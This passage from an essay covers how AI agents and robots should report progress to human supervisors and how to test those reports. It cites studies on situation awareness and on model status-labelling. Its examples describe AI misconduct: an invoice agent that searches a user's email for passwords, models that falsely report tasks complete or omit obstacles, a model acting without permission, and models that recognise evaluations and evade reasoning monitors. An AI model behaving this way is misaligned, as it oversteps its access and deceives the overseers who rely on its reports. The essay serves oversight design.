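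In their position paper *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) prefer to leave most of the timing to the user. They argue that a background task should continue by itself and be easy to return to. The user can *delegate* a goal in words, *adjust* it with a button or slider, or *check* its current state.

The software keeps a record of each task's goal, constraints, observed state, available actions and history. The display reads from this record, so the user doesn't have to reread a conversation to find out what is going on. If the software can't establish the current state, the display should show that the state is uncertain.

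The prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds without activity, and pointing at it opens a card with more detail. When the agent needs an answer, its question appears at the edge of the screen and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. The cursor remains in the document the user is typing in.

The paper reports no user study, and its examples are background music, a clock with a countdown, share prices and the number of stars on a software project, all of which a user can forget to check with little consequence. In the invoice task, a user absorbed in other work could miss the wrong date format until the end, because an agent that has misread a date would not stop to ask about it. A status view suits tasks where the user can easily undo mistakes, and it can also make scheduled check-ins quicker.

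### Progress messages between check-ins

Agents also send short progress messages that need no answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a message every one to three steps, and at least one every six steps or ten tool uses. Most should be one or two sentences long and cover the outcome so far, the next steps and any open questions. Longer messages should be kept for real milestones.

If a step takes 10 seconds, as in two of Zhou's tasks, that means a message every 10 to 30 seconds. This is fine in a window the user can ignore, but too frequent for phone notifications. The guide describes programmers working alongside the agent and gives no experimental evidence for its numbers.

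An opening message may be worth more than later ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends that an agent write one or two sentences before starting a multi-step task, acknowledging the request and stating the first step, because people notice how long they wait before anything appears. The message also gives the user an early chance to catch a misunderstanding.

Newer models tend to write less while they work. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model sends fewer updates than its predecessor, especially on long tasks, and users may see nothing from it for minutes. Before developers ask for more updates, the guide advises them to check that their software displays the ones the model already sends, and to remove old instructions that told models that wrote more to save everything for the end.

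OpenAI warns developers moving from older set-ups that asking a model for plans and status updates can make it stop before it has finished. It recommends labelling each message as either commentary or the final answer, so that an interim message doesn't end the task.

For runs that last hours, Anthropic suggests scheduled checks on the agent and a separate channel for messages that the user must see word for word. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2, earlier updates collapse out of sight once the final answer appears, so users should not need to have read them. A request for a decision therefore needs its own place on the screen.

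### One person, many agents

A person with several agents running has less attention for each, and every check-in interrupts something else. The best interval then gets longer. In one of Zhou's simulated tasks, confirming a result took 10 seconds, inspecting a step 3 seconds and redoing a step 10 seconds. At a success rate of 99 percent per step, the best interval would be 12 steps, or two minutes of the agent's work. Two adjustments make a large difference:

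| What counts as a cost to the user | Best interval | Agent's working time between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming, inspecting and waiting for repairs | 12 steps | 2 minutes |
| The same, plus 20 seconds to resume other work | 21 steps | 3.5 minutes |
| The same, but without waiting, because the user does other things | 48 steps | 8 minutes |

At 48 steps, each check takes the user about 56 seconds on average, including the search for any error. By the formula used earlier for robots, one person could handle between nine and ten agents (480 ÷ 56 + 1), with no time left for anything else. If the person can be busy with agents for only 70 percent of working time, the limit that Mitchell and colleagues cite, the number falls to six. Correcting the agents' errors would reduce it further.

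The formula also assumes that check-ins come one at a time. If five agents reach theirs together, the last one waits almost four minutes for the user. OpenAI's guide describes a partial solution, a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask a question and continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The invoice agent could ask about the date format and copy the amounts while it waits for a reply.

Jin and colleagues point out that individually reasonable requests can add up to constant interruption, and that prioritising one task makes the others easy to overlook. They leave the problem open. A sensible arrangement would send requests about irreversible actions to the overseer immediately and collect routine confirmations in a list, sorted by how soon each agent will run out of other work.

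## Writing reports and checking that they are true

Someone who checks an agent every eight minutes, or hears from a robot only when it needs help, has to learn from each report what happened since the last one. Each report has to contain more when there are fewer of them. Its accuracy also matters more, because the reader has seen too little of the work to notice a mistake.

### What a report should contain

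A useful report helps its reader reach all three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. The US Army Research Laboratory built a model on this idea, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model. *Transparency* here means how well a display lets people follow what a system is doing and why. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe three levels of information that the system should provide:

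1. its current state, goals and plans;
2. the reasoning behind its choices, including the limits that its surroundings impose;
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain this is.

For the delivery robot stuck at the roadworks, a report based on this model might contain the following:

| Content | Report on robot 3 |
|---|---|
| What changed | Robot 3 has stopped on the pavement |
| Why | A fence around roadworks blocks its only route |
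| What is expected next | It will stay there, in the way of pedestrians, and its order will be late |
| How sure the system is | The camera shows the fence clearly, but not whether there is a gap at the far end |
| What the person must decide | Steer it round by remote control, or cancel the delivery |

The last row is an addition to the model, which covers what a system should show but not what the reader has to do about it. It belongs in the report because an operator could understand everything about the fence and still wonder whether anyone needs to act.

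"What changed" should mean what changed since the last report the recipient read. If the operator already knows about the fence, the next report should start with what is new, such as a second robot arriving behind the first.

Few reports need all five items. A report that a parcel has arrived needs only the first. When time is short, the decision should come at the top, because the reader may wait for the end of the message before acting, as Wang's drivers may have done. Camera pictures, the planned route and the full log can go below the report for anyone who wants them.

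### Adding reasons and predictions

The Army laboratory tested the model on 45 students, who watched a simulated ground vehicle travel with a squad of soldiers. Fifteen saw only the vehicle's current status, shown by four icons (battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception) that turned from green to yellow or red. Another fifteen also saw coloured zones on the map that explained changes in status, such as an area with radio jamming. The remaining fifteen saw the zones, an indication of how certain each one was, and a second set of icons showing the vehicle's predicted status at the end of its route.

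Boyce and colleagues expected both awareness and workload to rise with each addition, but neither clearly did. On the four questions used to compare all three groups, people scored 78, 78 and 76 percent on average. They rated their workload at 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, and these differences were not significant. With only fifteen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers say it is best treated as a pilot study.

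The reasons did what reasons are for. Asked why the vehicle's resources had fallen, people who saw only its status scored 31 percent. Those who also had the zones scored 86 percent, and those with zones and predictions 79 percent. (The researchers left this question out of the main comparison because the status-only group had no way to see the answer.)

Participants made little use of the predictions. When asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people with the fullest version named the current-status icons and none named the predicted ones. Only three named the zones, compared with 11 in the group that had zones but no predictions, so the extra material may have drawn attention away from the explanations. But the experiment was unlikely to show much benefit from predictions, because none of its eight questions was directly about what would happen next.

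*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals, although results varied with the task and the display. Reading the system's reasons takes time, but it saves people from having to work them out.

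In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) tested explanations on a much larger group of 340 American drivers. The drivers watched six short videos in which a self-driving car did something unexpected. In one, the car stopped abruptly because a pedestrian was about to cross from behind a bus. The shortest explanation was "Running pedestrian detected". A longer one added "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street", and the longest also gave a "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian". A control group saw no explanation.

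The researchers paused each video to ask people what was going on. People answered better with any of the three explanations than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. Some of this gain was probably due to overlap between the explanations and the questions. One sample question was which road user was in front of the car, and a text that mentions a pedestrian largely answers it.

People trusted the car most with the middle version, but they also reported a higher workload than people with the shortest version or none. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that this group was working harder to interpret the scene. The longest version casts doubt on that explanation, because it contained all of the middle version's text and more but did not raise workload significantly above that of the control group. The higher workload with the middle version may be due to chance.

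The prediction was also unusual because it described a 90 percent risk of a collision if the car had not stopped, and left the passenger to infer what the car would do next. "Waiting for the pedestrian to cross" would have been more useful. So neither experiment was a fair test of predictions, and the evidence for including reasons is stronger. A designer could include only predictions that would change what the reader does. The forecast that robot 3's order will be late meets that standard, because the operator can warn the customer.

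### Vague words and single numbers

A report can avoid visible mistakes by being vague. *A transparency paradox* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether vagueness reassures passengers. Thirty-nine people took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator while a voice explained what the car was doing. On one ride, the voice used only general words, such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". On the other two, it named exactly what the car had detected.

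One of the specific rides contained a single wrong explanation out of 22, in which the car mistook another car for a van. On the other, 12 of 24 explanations were wrong. The car might announce, for example, that a traffic light was switched off when it was green. None of these mistakes affected how the car drove. Afterwards, people rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

| Ride | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
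|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific wording, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific wording, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People were significantly more anxious on the ride with frequent errors than on either of the other two. But they did not feel safer with general wording than with specific wording that was nearly always right.

Hiding harmless mistakes may be kind to a passenger who cannot intervene, but a remote operator or an engineer needs to know if a car is mistaking green lights for broken ones before this affects its driving. Omeiza and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the level of detail to the recipient. A report to an operator should be specific about whatever the decision depends on. For example, an operator can decide whether to wait or steer round from "roadworks fence" but not from "obstacle ahead".

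A score leaves out even more about a situation than a vague word does. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) gave robot operators three scores between 0 and 1, called semantic indicators, which summarised signs of human activity, radiation, and noise in the laser scanner that the robot used to navigate. A three-second warning sounded when a score rose.

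Operators searched a mock disaster site for victims, once with the scores and once without, and had five minutes each time. The robot followed a set route by itself unless the operator took over. Meanwhile, the operator had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images.

With the scores, the 14 people in the analysis responded faster when they needed to switch between automatic and manual control. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in their own awareness. They did not find significantly more victims, and they did no better on the shapes or in getting the robot back on time. The faster response may have come from the sound, which they heard only in the version with scores. Some people waited for the sound to finish before they took over.

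Ruan and colleagues made 12 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and none of the three significant results would remain so after a strict correction. They call the study exploratory, which is fair. The study suggests that a few well-chosen numbers can make supervision feel easier, but it does not yet suggest that people supervise better with them.

### Thirty lines of a log in four

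Software agents mostly report in words, and a detailed record of their work usually exists in a log. Suppose the invoice agent works through a small batch of twelve invoices on 30 July 2026 and produces this log:

```
 1  12 files found in folder
 2  Spreadsheet created
 3  Invoice 1: £420.00, dated 04/07/2026
 4  Date format not stated; assume month first (7 April)
 5  Row 1 saved
 6  Invoice 2: no. 5518, £1,150.00, dated 06/07/2026 (7 June)
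 7  Row 2 saved
 8  Invoice 3: scan blurred, total unreadable
 9  Retry at higher resolution: £880.00 or £830.00
10  Similar invoice from May found: £875.00
11  £880.00 chosen
12  Row 3 saved
13  Invoice 4: £95.50, dated 23/07/2026
14  Error: no month 23; read as 23 July
15  Row 4 saved
16  Invoice 5: £310.00, dated 09/07/2026 (7 September)
17  Row 5 saved
18  Invoice 6: no. 5518, £1,510.00
19  Same number as invoice 2; skipped as duplicate
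20  Invoices 7, 8 and 9 read
21  Rows 6 to 8 saved
22  Invoice 10: file needs a password
23  User's email searched for passwords; 2 found
24  Both passwords tried; both failed
25  Invoice 10 skipped
26  Invoices 11 and 12 read
27  Rows 9 and 10 saved
28  Spreadsheet checked: 10 rows, no empty cells
29  Email to finance office drafted, spreadsheet attached
30  Waiting for approval to send
```

A report that follows the outline above could be four lines long:

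1. Ten of the twelve invoices are in the spreadsheet. Invoice 6 is a duplicate and invoice 10 needs a password.
2. The email to the finance office is ready and will go out when you approve it.
3. All amounts are clear except on invoice 3, which is blurred: probably £880, possibly £830.
4. Do you want to approve the email now, or supply the password for invoice 10 first?

A user who trusts this report will send the finance office a spreadsheet full of wrong dates. The report is still good by most standards, since it covers what changed and why, what happens next, how sure the agent is and what the user must decide.

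The agent assumed in line 4 that the month comes first. Line 14 contradicts this, since there is no month 23, but the agent treated that invoice as an exception and carried on. Every date with a day of 12 or lower is therefore suspect. The third line of the report covers only the doubt the agent recognised, about one blurred number.

Two other omissions are easier to miss. "Duplicate" is the agent's conclusion, and the log shows that invoice 6 has the same number as invoice 2 but a different total. It could be a corrected invoice, in which case the agent kept the wrong one. "Needs a password" leaves out that the agent searched the user's email for passwords and tried two of them, which the user might want to know before giving the agent access to email again.

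A better third line would be: "I assumed that dates have the month first, but invoice 4 is dated 23/07. Invoice 3 is blurred and probably says £880, but possibly £830." The user would see the problem at once. An agent's instructions could require it to report any assumption that affects more than one item, any evidence against that assumption, and any attempt to get past a restriction. However, the agent may not recognise that it is making an assumption.

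An agent's own note-taking can cause similar losses. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, earlier models compressed long programming sessions into summaries, and each compression could drop details such as why a fix had failed. The newer model can keep notes and search the earlier record. People need the same access, so the log should remain available after the agent has summarised it.

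An agent also accumulates assumptions when nobody answers its questions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra then proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user on consequential decisions. A user who returns after an hour needs a list of those assumptions at least as much as a list of finished steps.

### How accurately agents report their progress

The four-line report left things out, but it was right that ten rows were finished and the email was waiting. Agents sometimes report the state of their work incorrectly. In one simulated telephone-support task, an agent measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second when the task required at least 200. The agent still declared the work done, and the software running it stopped.

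The example comes from Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, who tested whether AI models can correctly report what stage a task has reached. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four labels:

- it still needs information;
- it is ready to act, but nothing has changed yet;
- something has changed, but the task is not finished;
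- the task is completed.

To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated system and checked its state. They did this before looking at the model's label so that it could not influence their answer. The system's state does not distinguish the first two labels, so they accepted either one until something had changed.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
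|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

A supervisor who relied on GPT-5.5's labels would have been well informed at the beginning and end of a task but nearly always misinformed in the middle, when it is still possible to change the outcome.

Five models were least accurate at labelling a task's stage when the task was partway through. Of their wrong labels at that point, 82 to 90 percent were for a stage before any action. A user who believes nothing has changed may cancel the task and assume there is nothing to undo. In the other 10 to 18 percent, the models reported completion too early, which is worse if it means nobody finishes the job.

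GPT-6 Astra got all 726 mid-task labels right, but it often labelled finished tasks as unfinished. The researchers think it may have interpreted "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. Some tasks end when the agent passes the customer to a human, which completes the agent's part without solving the problem. In the other tasks, the model nearly always labelled the task as unfinished until the customer confirmed that the problem was fixed. A designer can reduce such misunderstandings by defining completion for each kind of task. Until then, labelling a finished task as unfinished is less harmful than the opposite mistake, because it leads to an unnecessary check instead of a missed failure.

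Reports also need to be in a format the supervisor's software can read. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped their labels in extra code, which the percentages in the table ignore. Under strict scoring, which did not ignore the code, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, even though all its mid-task labels were otherwise correct. A supervisor whose software read labels that strictly would have received no usable labels from it.

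### Missing reports and wrong reports

Leaving out a report is a different failure from giving a wrong one. On τ²-bench, eleven models did the full set of telephone tasks. Seven of them gave a label in at least 93 percent of messages, and the other four in 10 percent or fewer.

Wang and colleagues also built a more controlled test, StageIF, from 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants. Once the meeting has moved, the agent should report that one step is done and another remains. It can fail by replying without the label, notifying the participants without reporting first, garbling the label or claiming that everything is finished. The script fixes everything that happened earlier, so a mistake at one point cannot carry over to the next.

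Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported significantly less reliably before the end of a task than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Most of this drop came from models skipping reports or taking actions instead of reporting. Wrong labels accounted for about 14 points at most, whereas on τ²-bench they were the main problem for several models. How an agent fails evidently depends on the task, so a designer can't assume that a model that always reports on one task will also do so on another.

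Telling the model the true stage, so that it only had to copy it, helped little. Adding a reminder immediately before the reply improved reporting by at most 9 percentage points. Yet when nine models only had to mark their final reply, they succeeded 99 percent of the time. The models could produce a label, but often didn't while they still had work to do. It therefore seems safer to have ordinary software generate the mid-task reports wherever it can read the state of the task.

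Handovers carry a particular risk of false reports. When the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, although the task was just as unfinished as before. A person who reads "completed" has no reason to check whether the other system did its part.

These tests scored only the labels, not the surrounding text. A message telling the customer that the network settings have changed and a speed test comes next may still inform a human reader well, even if its label is wrong. The results give the strongest reason for caution about progress bars, dashboards and automatic stopping rules, which use only the label. Wang and colleagues conclude that such software should not rely on the model's report alone.

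### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Software can reject a message that lacks a required label, but it can't easily detect when a report leaves out an obstacle, because the report still looks complete. OpenAI found that both of its newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work, according to a passage from its safety documentation that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

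Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is better at the work itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work. A model can therefore get better at its work without getting better at reporting on it. The improvement may even make omissions harder to notice, since a capable agent can often work around a missing file and deliver something that looks finished.

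A designer can require the agent to fill in a line for obstacles in every report, even when there were none. An agent that ran into a missing file would then have to mention it or falsely write "none". An auditor can check a false "none" against the log far more easily than an omission.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026 because, in tests, the model had sometimes continued without asking for permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done. These faults are worse together than either is alone, because a user can't object to an unauthorised action that the report leaves out.

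### Triggers that read the environment

The obvious remedy is to get the most important facts from a source other than the agent. In the invoice task, a short program could compare the number of rows with the number of files, and flag any invoice dated later than today. On 30 July it would flag an invoice dated 7 September, and the user would soon discover the date format mistake even if the agent hadn't noticed it.

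The same check would accept 7 April and 7 June, which are also wrong. If invoice 5 had not been in the batch, nothing would have looked suspicious. Such checks find only what somebody thought to look for, and Wang and colleagues point out that somebody has to write them for each task.

Robots offer more to measure. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, explain how to calculate scores like the ones that their operators saw. For radiation, the formula is

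score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(8 − 8*G*))

where *G* is the sensor's reading in microsieverts an hour. The score stays near 0 for ordinary background radiation, reaches 0.5 at *G* = 1 and is already 0.98 at *G* = 1.5. It comes straight from a sensor, so it rises whether or not the robot's navigation software treats the place as dangerous.

But an independent number is not necessarily meaningful. Ruan and colleagues describe a radiation score of 1 as a level that could instantly damage the robot, yet they set it at 1.5 microsieverts an hour, which is less than airline passengers usually receive at cruising height. That setting may have suited the mock disaster site, but an operator elsewhere would get false alarms. Their score for signs of human activity divides by the variation in distance to the detected belongings, so the formula as printed is undefined when the robot detects only one item, such as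 a phone.

A measurement can also be wrong, as the valve indicator was at Milford Haven. And the check is independent only if the agent can't alter what is being measured. For example, an invoice agent that can delete files from the folder could make the number of rows match the number of files without copying the missing invoices.

### Links from each claim to its record

When no program can easily check a claim, the report can link to the evidence. A link on "Invoice 6 is a duplicate" would open the scans of invoices 2 and 6 side by side, and the user would see within seconds that the totals differ. Links also help the user find the first wrong step faster when a result looks wrong.

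The link should lead to the original record, not to another statement by the agent. In line 19 of the log, the agent also calls invoice 6 a duplicate, but this only repeats its conclusion. Scans, saved files, the email itself and the output of a test are better evidence.

Links don't help users notice what a report leaves out. The four-line report doesn't mention dates, so it has no link about them to click. Many people also won't open links in a report that looks fine, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. A designer can make users more likely to check the crucial evidence by showing it in the report itself, for example with a small picture of the blurred total beside the two possible readings.

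### Auditing a sample of reports

An audit can find omissions if the auditor reads the log before the report. In that order, the auditor has a good chance of noticing what the report left out at line 14. Reading the four-line report first will probably lead them only to confirm that there are ten rows and a blurred total.

Auditing every report takes too long, but an auditor can learn a lot from a random sample. Ten agents that each report every eight minutes produce 600 reports in an eight-hour day. Auditing 30 of them at two minutes each takes an hour. If 2 percent of reports contain a serious error, one day's sample has a 45 percent chance of including at least one. If the auditor finds no serious errors in 300 reports over ten days, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. If they notice only half of the serious errors, they can be equally confident only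 that it is below 2 percent.

The reports checked should come from as many different tasks as possible, because errors cluster within runs. Among the three models whose accuracy fell most during τ²-bench tasks, every mid-task report was wrong in 44 to 67 percent of the runs that had several. An auditor therefore learns much less from ten reports on one run than from one report on each of ten runs. The sample should also include reports from every stage, since an audit of final reports alone would have rated GPT-5.5 well and GPT-6 Astra poorly.

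Audits of ordinary work are more informative than staged tests. The passages thezvi quotes also state that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Auditors should therefore compare reports with files, messages and recorded actions, and not rely on the agent's written reasoning.

An audit finds a false report hours or days after someone has acted on it. That is soon enough to correct the agent's instructions or check its work more often, but too late to recall an email. Before approving something irreversible, the user should open the spreadsheet itself and compare a few rows with the scans.

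## Testing whether the reporting works

A complete and accurate report can still fail if the person reads it too late, forgets it or responds to it wrongly. To test whether reports work, a designer has to watch people use them and measure what those people know, how busy they are and how well they handle problems. Researchers have standard tools for this, but all of them miss some things, and some change what they measure.

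### Questions while the task is frozen

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the screens, asks the person what is going on and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. An operator of delivery robots might have to answer:

- Which robots are standing still? (perception)
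- Why has robot 3 stopped? (comprehension)
- Which robot will need help next? (projection)

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, sets out the recommended procedure. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into a run, and later ones should be three to six minutes apart. Each should last at most two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. Experimenters should keep the scores for the three levels separate, since a reporting policy can improve one and harm another. The information panel for Army pilots apparently improved projection but worsened comprehension.

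When reports are periodic, the experimenter should also record how long before each freeze the last one arrived, because an operator who has just read the five-minute list will score better than one who is about to receive the next.

Hiding the screens makes SAGAT partly a test of memory. An operator with a good map may not remember which robots are moving but could find out in two seconds. That operator would still score lower, so SAGAT may underrate on-request access to information. It is also impractical on a real street because the traffic can't be paused.

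### Questions during the task

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the person answers questions while the task continues and the screens stay visible. A signal shows that a question is waiting, and the person accepts it when ready. The experimenter then measures how quickly and accurately they answer. A fast, correct answer means that they either knew the information or knew where to look, which is what people need when information is available on request.

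But people tend to accept questions when they are less busy, so SPAM can miss the moments when they know least. The time they take to accept is worth recording as a rough sign of workload. Other real-time probes work similarly but don't let the person postpone the question.

### The comparison of 243 studies

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies compared these methods. One of its measures was *sensitivity*, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers expected, for example between two displays. Sensitivity was 94 percent for SAGAT, 73 percent for real-time probes and 64 percent for SPAM.

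The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The 94 percent covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with an adequate sample and separate results for each level or question. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5 percent, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*. Endsley also invented SAGAT, although many different teams ran the studies.

Sensitivity in this sense also differs from accuracy. If a new display doesn't affect awareness, a method that correctly shows no difference counts as insensitive, and one that shows a difference by chance counts as sensitive.

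In a reply titled *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticise how the meta-analysis counted results. The meta-analysis gave a paper full marks if at least one of its results was statistically significant, however many were not. They examined this rule mainly for another measure, how well awareness predicts performance, but note that the sensitivity scores use the same rule.

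The rule matters a great deal for SAGAT, which has many questions. If an experimenter tests ten independent questions at the 5 percent level and there is no real difference on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Analysing SAGAT question by question, as Endsley recommends, therefore gives it more chances to count as sensitive.

Bakdash and colleagues compared the meta-analysis with all 241 correlations between awareness and performance reported in 38 of its papers. The average correlation was 0.46 in the meta-analysis, which included only significant or nearly significant results, but 0.29 across all 241. Even 0.29 may be too high, because they found another 139 results that researchers had evidently calculated but not reported in detail.

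A broader meta-analysis, Bakdash (2021), found an average correlation of 0.26 across 678 results from 77 papers, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. The results varied widely, with a plausible range for a single result of −0.15 to 0.60.

The original count still influences advice on AI. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls situation awareness critical to performance and cites 47 studies from Endsley's meta-analysis in which it was predictive. Under the at-least-one rule, a study could be counted among the 47 with one significant result out of ten.

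SAGAT may well be the more sensitive method, but a 30-point gap is not a good reason to choose it. A better SAGAT score also doesn't show that a reporting policy will lead to fewer missed problems. A designer can check that only by deliberately causing a failure and measuring what people do.

### When a question acts as a report

Asking an operator "Is robot 3 still moving?" alerts them that it might have stopped. With SPAM, the operator can look at once and discover a problem that no alert had reported. SAGAT hides the screens, but the operator may look for stopped robots as soon as the simulation resumes. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a related objection by Sarter and Woods, that the questions can prompt people to recall things they would not otherwise have thought about.

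Asking operators questions during a test biases comparisons between reporting policies by making quiet policies look safer than they would be in use. An operator who already gets a report every minute gains little from a question every five minutes, but for one who would otherwise hear nothing for half an hour, the questions amount to a periodic report. Kim, Borst and Mulder deliberately used questions in this way to keep air traffic supervisors engaged.

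In Endsley's meta-analysis, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found either effect for SAGAT. That favours SAGAT, but zero out of 11 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 24 percent. Many of these studies were also too small to detect a modest effect, and Bakdash and colleagues object to treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

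A designer can measure how much the questions distort the test by running some sessions without them and comparing how many planted problems operators miss. In the sessions with questions, most of the questions should be about robots that are working normally, and none should mention a planted problem until the operator has found or missed it.

### Ratings of awareness and workload

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to rate their own awareness after a task. Its usual score, which the vibrating-vest experiment also used, is

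SART = understanding − (demand on attention − attention available)

SART is easy to run and doesn't interrupt anyone, but most studies in Endsley's comparisons found no significant correlation between it and SAGAT. It seems to measure confidence and workload as much as knowledge.

People tend to rate their awareness higher after a good result. They also can't lower their rating for something they never noticed, so an operator who missed a stuck robot may report excellent awareness. Measuring confidence is still useful alongside a test of knowledge, because an operator who is confident but wrong won't check.

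The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, chose these six factors after analysing ratings from 16 experiments. They warned that people define workload differently, that there is no objective standard for checking a rating, and that comparisons across different kinds of task generally mean little. It is therefore safest to compare ratings from the same people doing the same task under two reporting policies.

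Even then, a null result is weak evidence. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, tested NASA-TLX and a rival questionnaire on a typical computer task. They found little evidence that the two agreed with each other or responded to differences that matter to designers.

A score also doesn't show when someone is overloaded. Braarud and Pignoni (2023) write in *Behavioral Indicators* that it is hard to determine the nature of excessive workload with any of the workload measures for control rooms. A single rating for an hour can also hide five minutes of overload among 55 quiet ones, so operators should rate the busy and quiet periods separately.

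### Performance and preference

Missed events, response times and wrong interventions show more directly whether the reports lead to the right action. To count missed events, the experimenter needs a list of everything that went wrong, including problems the system did not detect. A log of alerts leaves out any problem that didn't trigger one.

Average response times can hide missed problems. Suppose ten operators each face a stuck robot. Under one reporting policy, eight respond in 20 seconds and two in 90, an average of 34 seconds. Under another, eight respond in 20 seconds and two never respond, so the average of the recorded times is 20 seconds and the worse policy looks faster. A better measure is the share of problems that operators deal with before a deadline.

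Timing should start when the robot gets stuck, not when the message arrives. Otherwise, if a policy holds back every message for a minute, that minute isn't counted.

Wrong interventions include taking over a robot that was working properly and responding incorrectly to one that wasn't. If a test doesn't count these, the best reporting policy might appear to be one that makes operators so nervous that they take over every robot that hesitates.

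Preference can conflict with all of these measures. In Wang's simulator, more than half of the drivers gave their top ranking to the assistant whose messages they were slowest to act on. *When2Talk* asked passengers for ratings but did not measure safety.

People judge a reporting policy by what they experience. They notice every annoying message, but they probably won't notice that they steered a second late, and they may never learn what they missed. Their ratings also can't reflect a rare disaster unless they had one during the test.

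People mute or switch off reports they dislike, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests. One sensible rule is to set limits on misses and late responses before the test, reject any reporting policy that exceeds them, and let users choose among the rest.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose operators miss 10 percent of stuck robots under the present policy, and a designer wants to know whether a quieter one would raise this to 20 percent. Each person works under one policy and faces one stuck robot. The number needed in each group is approximately

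*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The test therefore needs about 200 people per group, or 400 in all. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent would take about 680 per group.

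Few studies of reporting have nearly enough participants. In the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues examined, the median sample was 24 people. Even with 24 people in each group, a test would detect the doubling of misses only about 16 percent of the time. A finding of "no significant difference in missed events" from such a study is therefore almost no evidence about whether a policy is safe.

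A significant result from a small test is also misleading. If 2 of 24 people miss the robot under one policy, at least 8 of 24 must miss it under the other for the difference to be significant. That is a gap of 25 percentage points, when the true gap is 10. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* describes this problem in medical research, where published effects from small studies are likely to be exaggerated.

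Giving each person several events reduces the number of people. The saving is limited because some people are more careful than others, so ten events from one person provide less information than one event from each of ten people. If the results of two events from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the numbers are:

| Events per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 196 |
| 5 | 55 |
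| 10 | 38 |
| 50 | 24 |

An operator who faces ten stuck robots in an hour will start to expect them, so the test should spread these events over several days. Comparing response times takes fewer people than comparing misses. About 63 people per group are enough to detect a difference in response time of half a standard deviation, and fewer are enough if everyone tries both policies.

### A test plan

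The designer should first replay past records through the new settings, then have people work with both the old and new policies in random order, rotating the planted events between the two.

1. **Baseline.** Measure misses, response times and workload under the present policy. If operators also have other work, measure how well they do it with no reports at all, to find out what the reports cost.
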